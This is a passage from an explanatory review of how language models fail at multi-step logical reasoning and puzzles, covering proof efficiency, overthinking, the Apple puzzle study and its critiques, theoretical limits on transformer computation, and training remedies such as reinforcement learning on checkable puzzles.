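To test this claim, researchers need problems that a model can solve correctly by a longer route than necessary. Opedal and colleagues used arithmetic problems of this kind, and measured the efficiency of a model's proof by dividing the number of statements in the shortest proof by the number in the model's proof.

Suppose Ryan has 5 cats, Eleanor has 3 more than Ryan, and a model is asked how many cats Eleanor has. The shortest proof has three statements: the two facts and the conclusion that she has 8. If the model also states how many dogs each of two neighbours has and adds them up, its proof has six statements and an efficiency of 3/6, or 50%.

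In the main test, about half of the facts in each problem were unneeded, and they could be combined to derive further useless results. Each prompt contained five examples of shortest proofs, so the models had direct proofs to imitate. The table covers only problems that the model answered correctly:

| What the unneeded facts share with the question | Llama-3.1-8B, efficiency (%) | Llama, derived statements only (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, efficiency (%) | Qwen, derived statements only (%) |
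|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2 | 71.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| The kind of object | 43.5 | 50.3 | 32.4 | 40.1 |
| The person | 47.5 | 63.0 | 34.4 | 51.5 |
| Both | 34.0 | 44.2 | 31.1 | 46.2 |

An efficiency of 34% corresponds to a proof about three times as long as necessary. Part of the excess could be harmless, since a model may repeat an unneeded fact only to dismiss it. The columns for derived statements leave out such repetitions, and the efficiencies there are still well below 100%. Llama matched the shortest proof exactly on at most 15 of the 500 problems in each row, and Qwen on at most 8.

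The same proofs also left out necessary statements. Llama's correct answers contained about 85% of the statements in the shortest proof, and Qwen's about 74%. Both models also added unnecessary statements, so evidence that they skip some cannot support the claim about shortest proofs.

Stating the answer in the problem made the proofs less direct. When the task was to show that Yanick has 5 drones, rather than to find how many he has, Llama's efficiency ranged from 23.6% to 45.3%. Opedal and colleagues had expected models to do worse on this version, because arithmetic problems are usually phrased as questions.

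Only these two small models followed the format that the efficiency measure requires. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% without unneeded facts to 97.6% with the most. R1 often used more tokens than the shortest proof needed, but token counts don't show whether it made extra inferences or used more words than necessary.

Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, came much closer to the shortest proof on a different test, ProofWriter. It scored 94.3% for efficiency, although only 79.6% of its proofs were entirely correct. ProofWriter problems have relatively few paths to explore, so the score does not show that the model would avoid detours on a problem full of distractions. Among the small models the researchers trained, those rewarded only for correctness were the most accurate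 but not the most direct, and adding a reward for direct search lowered accuracy.

The best evidence that models favour short reasoning paths comes from finished proofs by stronger models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared proof lengths on 17 problems that every model in a strong group had solved. GPT-5 wrote the shortest proofs, averaging 8.4 steps, and on each problem most models wrote proofs of the same length, probably because they had found the same proof. But problems that every model can solve are likely to be easy, with an obvious route. A short final proof can also follow a long search in the chain of thought.

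### Long answers to easy questions

Reasoning models often write far more than an easy question requires, which researchers call overthinking. According to the survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), models like o1 tend to solve easy mathematics problems several times over, and can show uncertainty even about 2 + 3. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) treats overthinking as using tokens that improve the answer little or not at all.

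*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines a set of easy questions with a set of hard ones. Without any thinking tokens, GPT-4o got 95.3% of the easy questions right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.4%, so extended thinking could add at most a few percentage points. On the hard questions, the same models scored 9.8% and 32.1%, which left much more room for longer reasoning to help.

Apple researchers reported in 2025 that models reasoned for too long on easy problems (overthinking) and too briefly on hard ones. A general preference for short paths would produce the second pattern but not the first.

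### Apple's four puzzles

The Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, came out in June 2025, and the researchers presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They used four puzzles whose size n they could increase step by step:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
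| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

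Each model had to list every move. A program then carried out the moves in order, recorded the first illegal one and checked whether the final position was right. Any legal solution counted, however long, so the test does not measure a preference for short solutions. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3.

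On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, even when the researchers equalised token budgets by allowing several attempts.

The puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed depended little on the number of moves required. On Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models solved more than half of the puzzles that took about a hundred moves, and their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Most models failed River Crossing with as few as three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Claude made its first illegal move around the fourth move. The researchers suggest that web training data contain few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

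The researchers also counted the tokens in each chain of thought. The count rose as the puzzles grew, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most answers were well below the token limit. The fall was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. The researchers interpret this fall as a fundamental limit on how a model's reasoning scales with difficulty.

The complete solutions extracted from Claude's reasoning show how it used its tokens. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early, then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often settled on an early wrong one.

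In another experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The Tower of Hanoi result is striking because the algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping algorithm gives much less guidance, since it tells the solver to try each possible move and backtrack when stuck. A model that followed it faithfully might have to explore many dead ends before finding the solution.

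### Objections to the Apple study

Later the same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse mainly reflected the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted every answer to such puzzles as a failure. Apple's revised paper leaves out these sizes. It explains that they need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but does not describe them as unsolvable. The correction does not affect the failures at three pairs.

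Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so the list of moves for n disks takes about

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

A solution takes about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13, so only the 13-disk solution exceeds the 64,000-token limit. The revised study drops all puzzles with more than 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, but argued that the models chose to stop. In another user's replication, one model said it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

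Stopping early cannot explain the illegal moves, though. According to the Apple researchers, the first error on an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that could apply the pattern correctly and merely cut its list short would have made only legal moves before stopping.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, to separate understanding the puzzle from writing out its moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore produce the standard algorithm, but they may have remembered it, because Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise. Writing the program also does not require keeping track of the disks through 32,767 moves. The Apple researchers had tested whether models could keep track of the disks,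 and their models failed even when given the algorithm.

Another objection was that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves. Finding a reasonably short solution is easy for a computer, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Models may therefore have attempted a harder problem than the one they were graded on. The revised paper drops the word "minimum" from the prompt.

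### How sudden was the collapse?

Lawsen notes that small errors add up over a long answer, as in the formula pⁿ for chains of inference. This matters especially for Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving n disks is

s = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

and its chance of solving n + 1 disks is s² × p, or almost exactly s². A model that solves seven disks half the time would therefore solve eight about 25% of the time, nine about 6% and ten less than 1%. This looks like a sudden collapse, although reliability per move is constant.

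The Apple researchers replied to a related objection, that random sampling of tokens causes errors in long answers. They had R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed. It failed on the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of them and none with nine disks. However, a model can still make occasional mistakes without random sampling, so this experiment does not rule out the build-up of small errors. On Blocks World, R1 failed at four blocks without randomness but did not collapse until 30 with it.

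The positions of the first errors are better evidence that something else went wrong. At the constant reliability in the example above, the first error in a failed eight-disk answer would come at about move 100 on average, twice as late as the researchers observed. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Its reliability per move apparently fell on larger puzzles, which the simple formula does not predict.

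Given these objections, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the original paper made. Reasoning models from early 2025 made illegal moves on fairly small puzzles even with many tokens left, and their chains of thought became shorter as the puzzles became too large for them to solve. The evidence for a fundamental limit is weaker, since small errors could explain much of the drop in accuracy on Tower of Hanoi, and all the models were from one generation.

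Newer models can carry out much longer procedures. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If it were equally reliable at moving disks, it would solve about 80% of its attempts at an eleven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2,047 moves. This is only a rough estimate, because tracking three pegs is harder than adding.

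The 2026 study by Utsho and colleagues also included Tower of Hanoi among its nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had high overall scores, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Apple had studied most closely, usually failed much earlier on densely constrained puzzles. The overall scores combine different puzzles and difficulty levels, so they do not establish a new collapse point for Tower of Hanoi.

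### Do models reason less when problems get harder?

An earlier study, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025, ICLR workshop), found the same fall in effort, but in only one model. It used a puzzle called Tents, in which the solver gets a grid with some trees and must place one tent directly beside each tree. Tents may not touch, even diagonally, and numbers at the edge show how many tents belong in each row and column. A computer can solve the puzzle in time proportional to the size of the grid, so larger grids require more work but no exponential search.

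None of the four reasoning models tested solved a grid with more than 100 cells. In the puzzles that R1 and o3-mini solved, the number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to grid size. Across all attempts, including failed ones, o3-mini's token count peaked at around 100 cells and then fell. The other models showed no such peak.

OpenAI lets users set o3-mini's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At the high setting, the model could solve grids of up to 10 × 10, but it also spent more tokens on small grids that it could already solve at a lower setting. Because the setting changes how many tokens the model spends on grids of the same size, it is doubtful that a fall in tokens marks a fixed limit on reasoning.

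Other results are mixed. R1 and o3-mini also wrote less on the hardest graphs in Rameshkumar and colleagues' test, while o1-preview's token count on ZebraLogic levelled off without falling. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as adding as many as 500 numbers or checking whether brackets match. Answers grew steadily longer as the problems did, and larger models were no more concise than small ones.

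This does not contradict the Apple study, because Laber and colleagues measured length only in correct answers. The fall in effort appears where models mostly fail, so a study that leaves out wrong answers would miss it. Accuracy in their test fell smoothly as problems got longer, at a rate that depended on the size of the model. For addition, they fitted the curve

accuracy = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

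where n is the number of numbers to add and ν sets how slowly accuracy falls. The value of ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters increased it by a factor of about 1.6, so a larger model could handle longer sums, but with diminishing returns.

### Dropping good ideas too early

A model can also give up on an idea too soon but keep writing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They studied R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on hard mathematics and science questions and used another model to divide each answer into "thoughts", meaning separate approaches to the problem. A new thought often begins with a word such as "alternatively".

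Wrong answers contained far more switches between thoughts than correct ones and used 225% more tokens. In one example, QwQ went through 25 thoughts on a geometry problem. Its first idea, to treat two equations as ellipses and look for their common points, could have led to the solution. The model dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and then guessed.

The researchers score underthinking by the share of a wrong answer that comes after its first promising thought. In the example, this is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. A wrong answer with no promising thought scores zero, because the model had none to abandon. R1 averaged 65.4% on the hardest questions in a set of competition problems and 37.0% on the 2024 exam for strong American high-school students. The second average covers only about eight wrong answers, since R1 solved 73.3% of the 30 exam problems.

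Marking errors probably inflate these scores. Two models, given the right answer, judged whether each thought could lead to it. In a check on 55 thoughts that had led to wrong answers, the method correctly rejected 81.8% and wrongly accepted the rest. If such errors were independent, the method would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one thought in an answer with ten bad ones. The finding that over 70% of wrong answers contained a correct thought could therefore come largely from judging errors.

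The difference in length also has a simpler explanation. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so long answers would often be wrong even if switching did no harm. But Wang and colleagues have some direct evidence that switching does harm, because QwQ's accuracy improved without further training when they made the words that introduce a new thought less likely.

Underthinking is almost the opposite of stopping early, since the model abandons an idea but keeps writing. Which one occurs seems to depend on the model and the task. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, several strong models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, wrote shorter proofs on average when they failed than when they succeeded. Others wrote extremely long failed proofs, the longest of which was 2,045 lines, by Gemini 2.5.

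## Why do these failures occur?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. Models may learn statistical shortcuts instead of logical inference. They may plan badly because they learn from finished proofs, which leave out dead ends. Search may be hard for them to learn even from ideal examples. And they can do only a limited amount of computation for each token they write. These explanations are compatible with one another, and each leaves some results unexplained.

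### Shortcuts in the training data

A model trained on questions and answers learns whatever helps it predict the answers. If a surface feature of the questions predicts the answers well, the model may rely on that feature and never learn to reason. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using BERT, an early example of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models.

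Their questions consist of facts such as "Alice is happy", if-then rules, and a statement to judge true or false. The questions contain no negation, and a proof takes at most six steps. The researchers first set BERT's parameters by hand, so that each layer after the first applied every usable rule once. This version answered every question of up to ten steps correctly. BERT therefore had enough capacity, but it was still unclear whether training would lead it to such a solution.

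Two methods generated the training questions. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The "labels first" method decides which statements will be true and then picks facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any question of this type.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 (%) | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depth 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
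| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned to apply the rules would do well in every row. The last row is especially odd because accuracy rises between depths 2 and 6, even though longer proofs offer more chances for error. Training on both kinds of question fixed the problem only for those two kinds. On a slightly altered version of the labels-first questions, accuracy at depth 6 was 55.2%.

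One of the shortcuts was the number of rules. Extra premises never undo a deduction, so a given statement is more likely to follow when a question has more rules. About half of the rules-first questions with 38 rules had the answer "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced most of the training data to remove this clue, accuracy on labels-first questions at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

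Removing every such clue is impractical, because clues become stronger in combination. Among questions with one particular combination of number of facts, number of rules and average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were "true". Balancing just those questions would have required generating more than 55 times as much data.

The experiment is strong evidence about BERT, which had to answer in one pass without writing any reasoning. It applies less well to models that write out a proof. The number of rules may suggest that the answer is "true", but it doesn't indicate which line to write next, so it would not cause the valid but misleading steps that text-davinci-002 wrote. Such a shortcut should also work on new questions generated in the same way as the training questions, yet models fail on some tasks even when the questions are generated that way.

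### Training on finished proofs

Textbook proofs usually leave out the author's false starts. Standard training adds to the problem through teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct text before it. Even if the model predicts a wrong token, its next prediction is still based on the correct text.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a very simple planning problem to show what can go wrong. In their "path-star" graph, several separate arms lead out from a centre. Suppose the centre is 4 and there are three arms:

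- 4 → 8 → 1 → 6
- 4 → 2 → 9 → 5
- 4 → 7 → 3 → 0

The prompt lists the nine links in random order, and the task is to find the path from 4 to 5. The answer is 4, 2, 9, 5.

Only the move from 4 to 2 requires planning. Three links leave 4, and nothing in those links shows which of them leads to 5. The easiest way to find out is to work backwards from 5, since only 9 leads to 5 and only 2 leads to 9. Each move after 2 is a simple lookup. When the model learns to predict 9, its input already includes "4, 2", and only one link in the prompt starts at 2.

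Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns the lookup quickly, and after that, training on the later moves doesn't help it learn to plan. It has to learn the whole backward search from the first move alone. This is hard because one wrong step usually leads the search to the wrong place, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a useless one. If there are c candidate operations for each of l steps, the model may have to find the one correct combination among cˡ, which is 100,000 for ten candidates and five steps.

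The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs of the same shape, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted the training data, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, the rate expected from guessing an arm. When they started a model on a random arm, it almost always followed that arm correctly to the end.

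In a second version, the models learned to write the same path backwards, starting from the goal. They did far better, and even models without pretraining could solve the task. The failure therefore came from the order of the training text, not the difficulty of the graph.

This closely resembles the "greedy reasoner" pattern of valid steps but a poor choice where paths branch. The two may not share a cause, though, because ordinary training text is much more varied than graphs of a single shape. Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the path-star failure is fragile. A small transformer failed the standard task even with only nine nodes, but several minor changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training.

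One of these changes hid or replaced some of the earlier moves during training, so that the model sometimes had to trace two or three links at once and got practice on parts of the full search. Another listed each arm's links in order, though still mixed with those of other arms. This helps because these models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Frydenlund concludes that the case against next-token prediction is unfounded, or at least very limited, although models trained with hidden moves still struggled on larger graphs.

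A result in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the original argument. A model memorised the links of one enormous path-star graph during training, so the prompt no longer needed to list them. The model also learned complete paths to some of the end points. With next-token training, it then found the paths to other end points, although nothing in the training guided its search for the first move.

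The model could choose the correct arm of the graph because training had arranged its internal representations of the nodes so that their similarity reflected distance on the graph, even for nodes that had never appeared together. The choice then took roughly one comparison instead of a long series of lookups. This kind of memory is not available in logic tests, which put their premises in the prompt, but the result shows that next-token training does not always prevent planning.

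### Learning to search

Search may be difficult for transformers to learn, whatever the text looks like. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, He and new co-authors investigated this by training small transformers on a practically unlimited supply of graphs. Each graph had a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next point on a path between them.

Choosing the next step of a proof poses the same problem. In one example, Alice is a mammal and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. Mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. "Alice has fur" is a valid step, but it leads only to the conclusion that she sheds.

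Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, one or two steps of lookahead are usually enough to choose the first move, and models trained on them failed when they needed to look further ahead. The researchers then built a balanced set, with equal numbers of graphs at each lookahead up to 20 and no easy clues to the answer. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer model was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

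They also changed parts of the trained models' computation and watched the effect to work out how the models searched. For each point, the model keeps a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer has recorded that point 3 is reachable from point 1 and point 5 from point 3, the next can record that point 5 is reachable from point 1. A set can double in size at every layer, so the distance a model can search grows exponentially with its number of layers.

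For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model from different random starting points. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that learned the task fell almost to zero. The researchers then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the size of the model, but found no clear relation between its size and the amount of training it needed.

Writing the search out step by step did not solve the problem either. In this version, the prompt included a record of a depth-first search, and the model had to add the next entry. Models with three layers could learn this task at every graph size tested, but the models still had more trouble as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but no less total computation.

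The study concludes that standard training will not make future transformers good at search. This is a bold inference from very small models trained only on graphs, and later results from Rameshkumar and colleagues do not fit it. On graphs with few branches, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate up to lookaheads of around 100, well beyond anything in the 2024 study. These models were much larger, had been trained on ordinary text and with reinforcement learning, and could write long chains of thought.

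A proof in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) also shows that the obstacle is not built into the architecture. The paper analyses a two-layer transformer that carries out a depth-first search. One part of the second layer gives a high score to each unvisited neighbour of the current point and cancels the score of those already visited. Another part gives a lower score to the point the search came from. The model therefore moves forward while it can and backtracks at a dead end.

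Gradient-based training can provably produce this mechanism from search records on a single small graph whose points have randomly shuffled names. The trained model then works on any graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose correctly at all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that transformers can learn to backtrack from training records that include backtracking, which finished proofs leave out. They designed the records for this purpose and fixed the first layer in advance, so their proof does not show that a language model will learn the same method from ordinary text.

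### Limits on computation

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. Within each layer it handles all the tokens in parallel. This makes training efficient, but it leaves few steps in which one result can depend on another.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved this formally. If a transformer's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length, then without a chain of thought it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length. A gate in these circuits may, for example, check whether most of its inputs are true.

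Many simple-sounding problems probably lie outside TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a common conjecture that TC⁰ circuits cannot decide whether two points in a graph are connected. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer this question immediately for graphs of every size. The same probably applies to deciding whether a statement follows from a set of if-then rules, which is the task in many of the tests of chain length.

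A chain of thought removes this barrier, because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much it adds. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before answering. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

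TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t tokens of reasoning. The left-hand part holds because a suitable transformer can simulate one step of the machine with each token. The right-hand part holds because a computer can simulate the transformer in roughly t² steps.

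A logarithmic number of tokens therefore adds very little. A number proportional to the length of the input lets a transformer keep track of any system with a fixed number of states, such as a row of switches. A polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the class known as P. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a slightly faster growth rate lets a transformer solve more problems. For an input of length n, for example, some problems are solvable with about n^2.1 tokens but not with n².

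Experiments agree with the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers learned three inherently serial arithmetic problems only when they could write intermediate steps.

With a chain of thought of polynomial length, a model can solve exactly the problems in P. House puzzles are NP-complete, so no polynomial length is enough for all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the worst case, the number of tokens needed may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

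### Why the theorems do not predict failure on a 6 × 6 puzzle

These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but a puzzle with six houses and six attributes has a fixed size, and at that size exponential growth may not be a problem. Suppose one method takes 2^(n/10) steps on a puzzle with n cells and another takes n³. With 36 cells, the first takes about 12 steps and the second takes 46,656. With 1,000 cells, the first takes about 10³⁰ steps and the second takes a billion.

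The theorems also concern the hardest puzzles of each size, and nearly all the others may be far easier.

Graph connectivity shows how far away such a limit can be. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can solve the problem without any chain of thought on graphs of up to

2^((d − 20)/2)

points. With 40 layers, this guarantees success on graphs of up to 1,024 points, and with 60 layers on graphs of more than a million, which is more than most prompts could hold. The true limits may be higher still.

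But this guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. The hand-built BERT and the trained one had the same architecture, but only the hand-built one fully implemented the rules.

That gap also means that a shortage of computation can't explain every failure. The number of layers needed to solve a path-star graph grows only logarithmically with arm length, so models should easily be able to solve one with five points per arm, yet they guessed. DeepSeek-R1 likewise overlooked links in its prompt while it still had plenty of tokens left.

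### Looking for plans inside the model

If a model plans before it writes, its internal computation should contain traces of the plan. But a model may hold information about a later word without using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore requires that a representation of the planned word both cause the model to write that word later and shape the words before it.

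One study tested Qwen3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters got over 80% of the "an" cases right, and its internal features for words such as "accountant" were active when it chose the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", amplifying them often corrected the error.

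Planning a whole line of verse was much harder. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that after a line ending in "grab it", the model chose "rabbit" before writing the next line, then built the line to lead up to it. The Qwen3 models also carried information about the rhyme forward. When the researchers changed that information at the end of the first line, the largest model tested switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so the models had not built the line around it.

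*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. At the line break, all the Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and the Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion held information about the coming text, but their output depended on an earlier word instead.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason models fail to plan ahead. If a model fails to plan for "an", the training text supplies the word anyway. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

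Research has found organised computation in models performing short logical inferences. *A Implies B* (2024) looked for the components that retrieve premises, process them and produce the answer to a propositional problem, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 11 kinds of rule in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found the same four mechanisms in all of them. Because its problems take only one or two hops, it can't show how a model selects the steps of a long proof. In a reasoning model, much of that selection may happen in the written chain of thought.

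### Matching the explanations to the failures

When models answer without a chain of thought, limited computation best explains their failures on **long chains**. This fits the test by Sinha and colleagues, in which models that reasoned first could add up far longer lists than models that answered at once. Shortcuts explain some failures on shorter chains. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning apparently used a shortcut when it failed most of the two-step equality questions, which have too few steps for the number of layers to be the problem.

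Once a chain has side branches, the model also has to choose between them. The lack of dead ends in training text and the difficulty of learning search then become relevant, but neither explains why R1 overlooked links in its prompt. A more likely cause is that a model's attention becomes too widely spread on complex tasks, as Song and colleagues report in their survey.

Shortcuts best explain the failures on **negation**. LLaMA-30B, for example, kept to the answer pattern of its worked examples when the question changed to "implausible". A single "not" adds hardly any computation and usually no search. Proof by contradiction is different because models may learn it poorly from finished text. The models in the study by Saparov and colleagues could not use it without an example. The evidence for shortcuts in negation comes only from the negation tests, since neither the questions that Zhang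 and colleagues gave to BERT nor the graph problems contained negation.

For **dense constraints**, limited search and computation are the main causes. On ZebraLogic, GPT-4o hardly ever withdrew a failed assumption, as a model might if it had learned mainly from finished solutions. o1-preview, which reasoned for longer and sometimes backtracked, solved far more puzzles. Shortcuts matter less, and mainly on tests with few possible answers. For example, GPT-4o labelled most long satisfiability problems "satisfiable".

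Exponential growth in the number of tokens may still limit models' ability to solve much larger puzzles. The ZebraExtreme results do not show where that limit lies, because the test did not include the strongest models.

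## What reduces the failures?

To solve a logic problem, a model has to read it correctly, choose useful steps, draw valid conclusions and notice its mistakes. Each of the main remedies helps with some of this work and leaves the rest to the model:

| Remedy | What it changes | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles | The model's parameters | Everything, without outside help |
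| Search while answering | How many steps and branches the model tries | Draw each conclusion and recognise promising branches |
| Translation for a solver | The solver draws the conclusions | State the problem correctly in code or logic |
| Proof checking | Invalid steps no longer count | State the problem correctly and find a proof |

### Training on puzzles that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles repeats a short loop, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out:

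1. The model receives a puzzle, usually one that a program has just generated.
2. It writes several answers.
3. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that rewarded answers become more likely and the others less likely.

Nobody has to write out a correct solution, and the checker can be much simpler than a solver. For example, a program can make a Sudoku puzzle by filling in a valid grid and hiding some of the cells, then accept any answer that obeys the rules.

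A puzzle teaches the model nothing if all its answers earn the same reward. If the model has a probability p of solving a puzzle and writes G answers, the chance that some are right and some wrong is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With 16 answers, this is almost 100% when p is 50%, but only about 15% when p is 1%. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the difficulty as the model improves. Whenever the model passes a set accuracy on the hardest current puzzles, such as 90%, the program adds a harder level.

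*Enigmata* (2025), a project led by the Chinese company ByteDance, applied the loop to 36 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and house puzzles. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that could solve few of the puzzles. First, DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight solutions to each puzzle, and the researchers trained the Qwen model to imitate correct ones, along with an equal amount of mathematics data. They then trained it with 370 steps of reinforcement learning on puzzles and competition mathematics.

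| Accuracy (%) | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles of the trained types | 12.6 | 46.6 | 62.6 |
| of which logic puzzles | 46.4 | 71.6 | 90.2 |
| of which search puzzles | 2.5 | 39.3 | 70.4 |
| of which graph puzzles | 7.3 | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| KOR-Bench, a separate puzzle test | 54.7 | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| 2024 competition mathematics | 16.6 | 62.0 | 60.6 |

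The model gained 50 points on the types of puzzle it was trained on and about 10 on KOR-Bench. More than half of the KOR-Bench gain came from imitating R1, and the mathematics in the training data may also have contributed.

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model using reinforcement learning on logic tasks alone, without mathematics or imitation. Its score on KOR-Bench rose from 10.9% to 62.2%. But the base model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and the ordinary chat version scored 54.7%, so 7.5 points is a fairer estimate of the gain. Some of the training tasks also overlap with those in KOR-Bench, although the researchers found no identical questions.

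### How far the training carries over

A stricter test keeps whole types of problem out of training. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on other algebra tasks raised its score on an unseen algebra task from 5.0% to 16.7%, and training on games raised its score on an unseen game from 0% to 3.3%, or about five right answers in 150. Training on logic tasks raised the model's score on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9% but slightly lowered its score on games.

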